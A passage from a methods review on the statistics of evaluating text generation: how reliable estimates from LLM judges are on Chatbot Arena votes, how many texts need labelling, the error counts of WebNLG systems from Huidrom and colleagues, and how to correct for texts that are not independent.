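Newer judge models have not always done better. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the votes in three comparisons, and the researchers used a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) as the human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points in width with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 with the weighted version.

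Chen and colleagues conclude that the weighted version is the best of these, as their theory predicts. But applying the usual formula to 41 to 49 human votes alone gives a width of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing. Preferences are harder to predict than missing triples, and J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

Small samples also make it hard to choose the weight. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weighted version can be worse than human labels alone if the correlation is too low for the number of labels. For n labels of normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Labels of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide here.

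Lee and colleagues make a similar comparison for the Rogan-Gladen correction, assuming unlimited automatic labels. If recall and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed 0.85 when half of the texts are faulty, and about 0.96 when 5% are, for the corrected estimate to beat one based only on the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

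The weighted version also did best in Fiedler's biology comparison, where it correctly identified Gemma as the better model. But it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true difference of 4.8.

### How many texts to label

The calculation is simpler with human labels alone, but the uncertainty is often larger than readers expect. If annotators find errors in 5 of 100 randomly chosen texts, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 11%. If they find none, the interval still extends to almost 4%.

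Comparing two systems takes more texts than measuring one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of a false positive. By that standard, distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 texts per system.

Testing both systems on the same graphs can reduce the number needed, because some graphs are difficult for every system. At best, the better system fails only on graphs where the other also fails, and about 155 graphs are enough. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, using the same graphs does not reduce the number.

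Automatic labels could also be used for the comparison. Detecting the difference between 13.5% and 17% flagged takes about 1,650 texts per system, and labelling that many automatically costs little. The result is meaningful only if the detector has the same recall and specificity on both systems, and collecting more automatic labels cannot show whether it does.

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations in program repairs by three language models on three tasks. They chose their sample size in advance and annotated 812 cases by hand, with 87 to 94 for each of the nine combinations of model and task. This gives each combination a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Hallucinations were common (72.7% of all cases), so this margin is adequate for a general description. It is less suitable for comparing models,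 because at rates near 73% the difference between two of the nine groups has a margin of about 13 points either way.

The same sample size would be too small for rare errors. At a rate of 5%, a group of 90 texts contains four or five faulty ones, and the interval runs from about 2% to 12%. The margin is still within 10 points, but it is larger than the rate itself.

### What 30 texts per system can show

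Huidrom and colleagues used far fewer texts in their 2024 comparison, only 450 for 15 systems. They chose the graphs to cover different sizes and topics. Each of the 15 annotators labelled two outputs from every system, in a Latin square design. A strict annotator therefore raises the counts for all systems by about the same amount. But only one person labelled each output, so the study can't show how much the annotators would have agreed.

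If 3 of a system's 30 texts contained an error, the interval for its error rate would run from about 3% to 26%. Annotating 430 texts for each of the 15 systems would have required 6,450 outputs instead of 450.

The study reports the number of errors, which gives somewhat more information than the number of faulty texts. These are the published counts.

| System | Type | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions | Total |
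|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSU Neural NLG | Neural | 11 | 8 | 6 | 25 |
| Baseline-FORGE2020 | Rule-based | 12 | 13 | 2 | 27 |
| DANGNT-SGU | Rule-based | 14 | 18 | 1 | 33 |
| Amazon AI | Neural | 15 | 19 | 0 | 34 |
| NUIG-DSI | Neural | 20 | 14 | 0 | 34 |
| CycleGT | Neural | 19 | 14 | 1 | 34 |
| bt5 | Neural | 16 | 19 | 0 | 35 |
| RALI | Rule-based | 13 | 21 | 2 | 36 |
| TGen | Neural | 18 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
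| GPT-3.5 | Large language model | 13 | 26 | 0 | 39 |
| cuni-ufal | Neural | 21 | 15 | 4 | 40 |
| FBConvAI | Neural | 16 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| Llama 2 70B | Large language model | 24 | 32 | 1 | 57 |
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab | Neural | 30 | 30 | 4 | 64 |
| NILC | Neural | 47 | 36 | 3 | 86 |

If errors occur independently, a count of 16 has a standard error of about 4, the square root of 16. The omission counts of the 13 systems other than NILC and Huawei range from 11 to 24, and they vary no more than expected if all 13 had the same omission rate. The uncertainty is actually larger, because a single missing triple can count as three omissions. The data therefore don't support a ranking of these 13 systems by omissions. NILC's 47 omissions are too many to explain by chance.

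Huidrom and colleagues conclude that rule-based systems make fewer errors than neural ones. The three rule-based systems average 32 errors each, and the ten neural systems that are not large language models average 43. Without NILC and Huawei, the neural average falls to 35, and the difference from 32 could easily be due to chance. The system with the fewest errors is neural.

The finding that large language models add more content has better support. The two models made 58 additions in 60 texts, or 29 per 30 texts, while the eleven other systems, again leaving out NILC and Huawei, averaged 16.5 per 30 texts. But two models from one period are a small sample of large language models, however many of their texts people annotate.

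All 450 texts can be used to answer questions about the 15 systems as a group. The omission rate was 0.30 per triple for graphs from topics absent from the WebNLG training data, and 0.14 for the others. By a rough calculation, these rates correspond to about 160 and 130 omissions, enough to make the difference convincing. The design was well suited to describing when systems in general make errors, but much less suited to ranking them.

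### Texts that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each text provides new information. The 71,644 BART texts of Faille and colleagues don't meet this condition, because they came from only 22,657 graphs.

The usual way to estimate the effect is to divide the number of texts by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of texts per graph and r is the correlation between labels for the same graph. With an average of 3.2 texts per graph and a correlation of 0.5, the 71,644 texts are worth about 34,000 independent ones. If all texts for a graph had the same label, they would be worth at most 22,657. (The number of texts per graph varied, which lowers these figures further.)

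In a dataset this large, the loss hardly matters for the overall rate. For an error rate of 5%, the margin of error grows from 0.16 to at most 0.28 percentage points, far less than the bias from a detector with a specificity of 0.90. The loss matters much more in small samples labelled by people. If 200 labelled texts came from 50 graphs with four texts each, a correlation of 0.5 within graphs would make them equivalent to 80 independent texts, and the standard error would rise from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

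Including several texts per graph can also change the error rate. Faille and colleagues gave BART the triples of larger graphs in up to six orders and kept only the distinct texts, while a graph with one triple has only one order. Larger graphs, and graphs for which BART's wording changed with the order, therefore contribute more texts. If those texts also contain more errors, the error rate per text will be higher than in a collection with one text per graph.

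The sample of program repairs has a similar problem. Cai and colleagues drew all nine groups from the same 832 bugs. In one task, a model could write several test cases for a single repair, and each test case could be drawn for annotation separately, so the same repair could enter the sample more than once. Treating the 812 cases as independent gives a margin of about 3 points around the 72.7%, but the real margin is probably somewhat larger.

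One solution is to keep one randomly chosen text per graph. Another is to keep all the texts but calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. That study compared 65,704 pairs of items, but they came from reviews of only 82 papers. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the pairs from each drawn paper, varied the classifier's recall and specificity within their own uncertainty, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. The same procedure would work for RDF, with graphs in place of papers.
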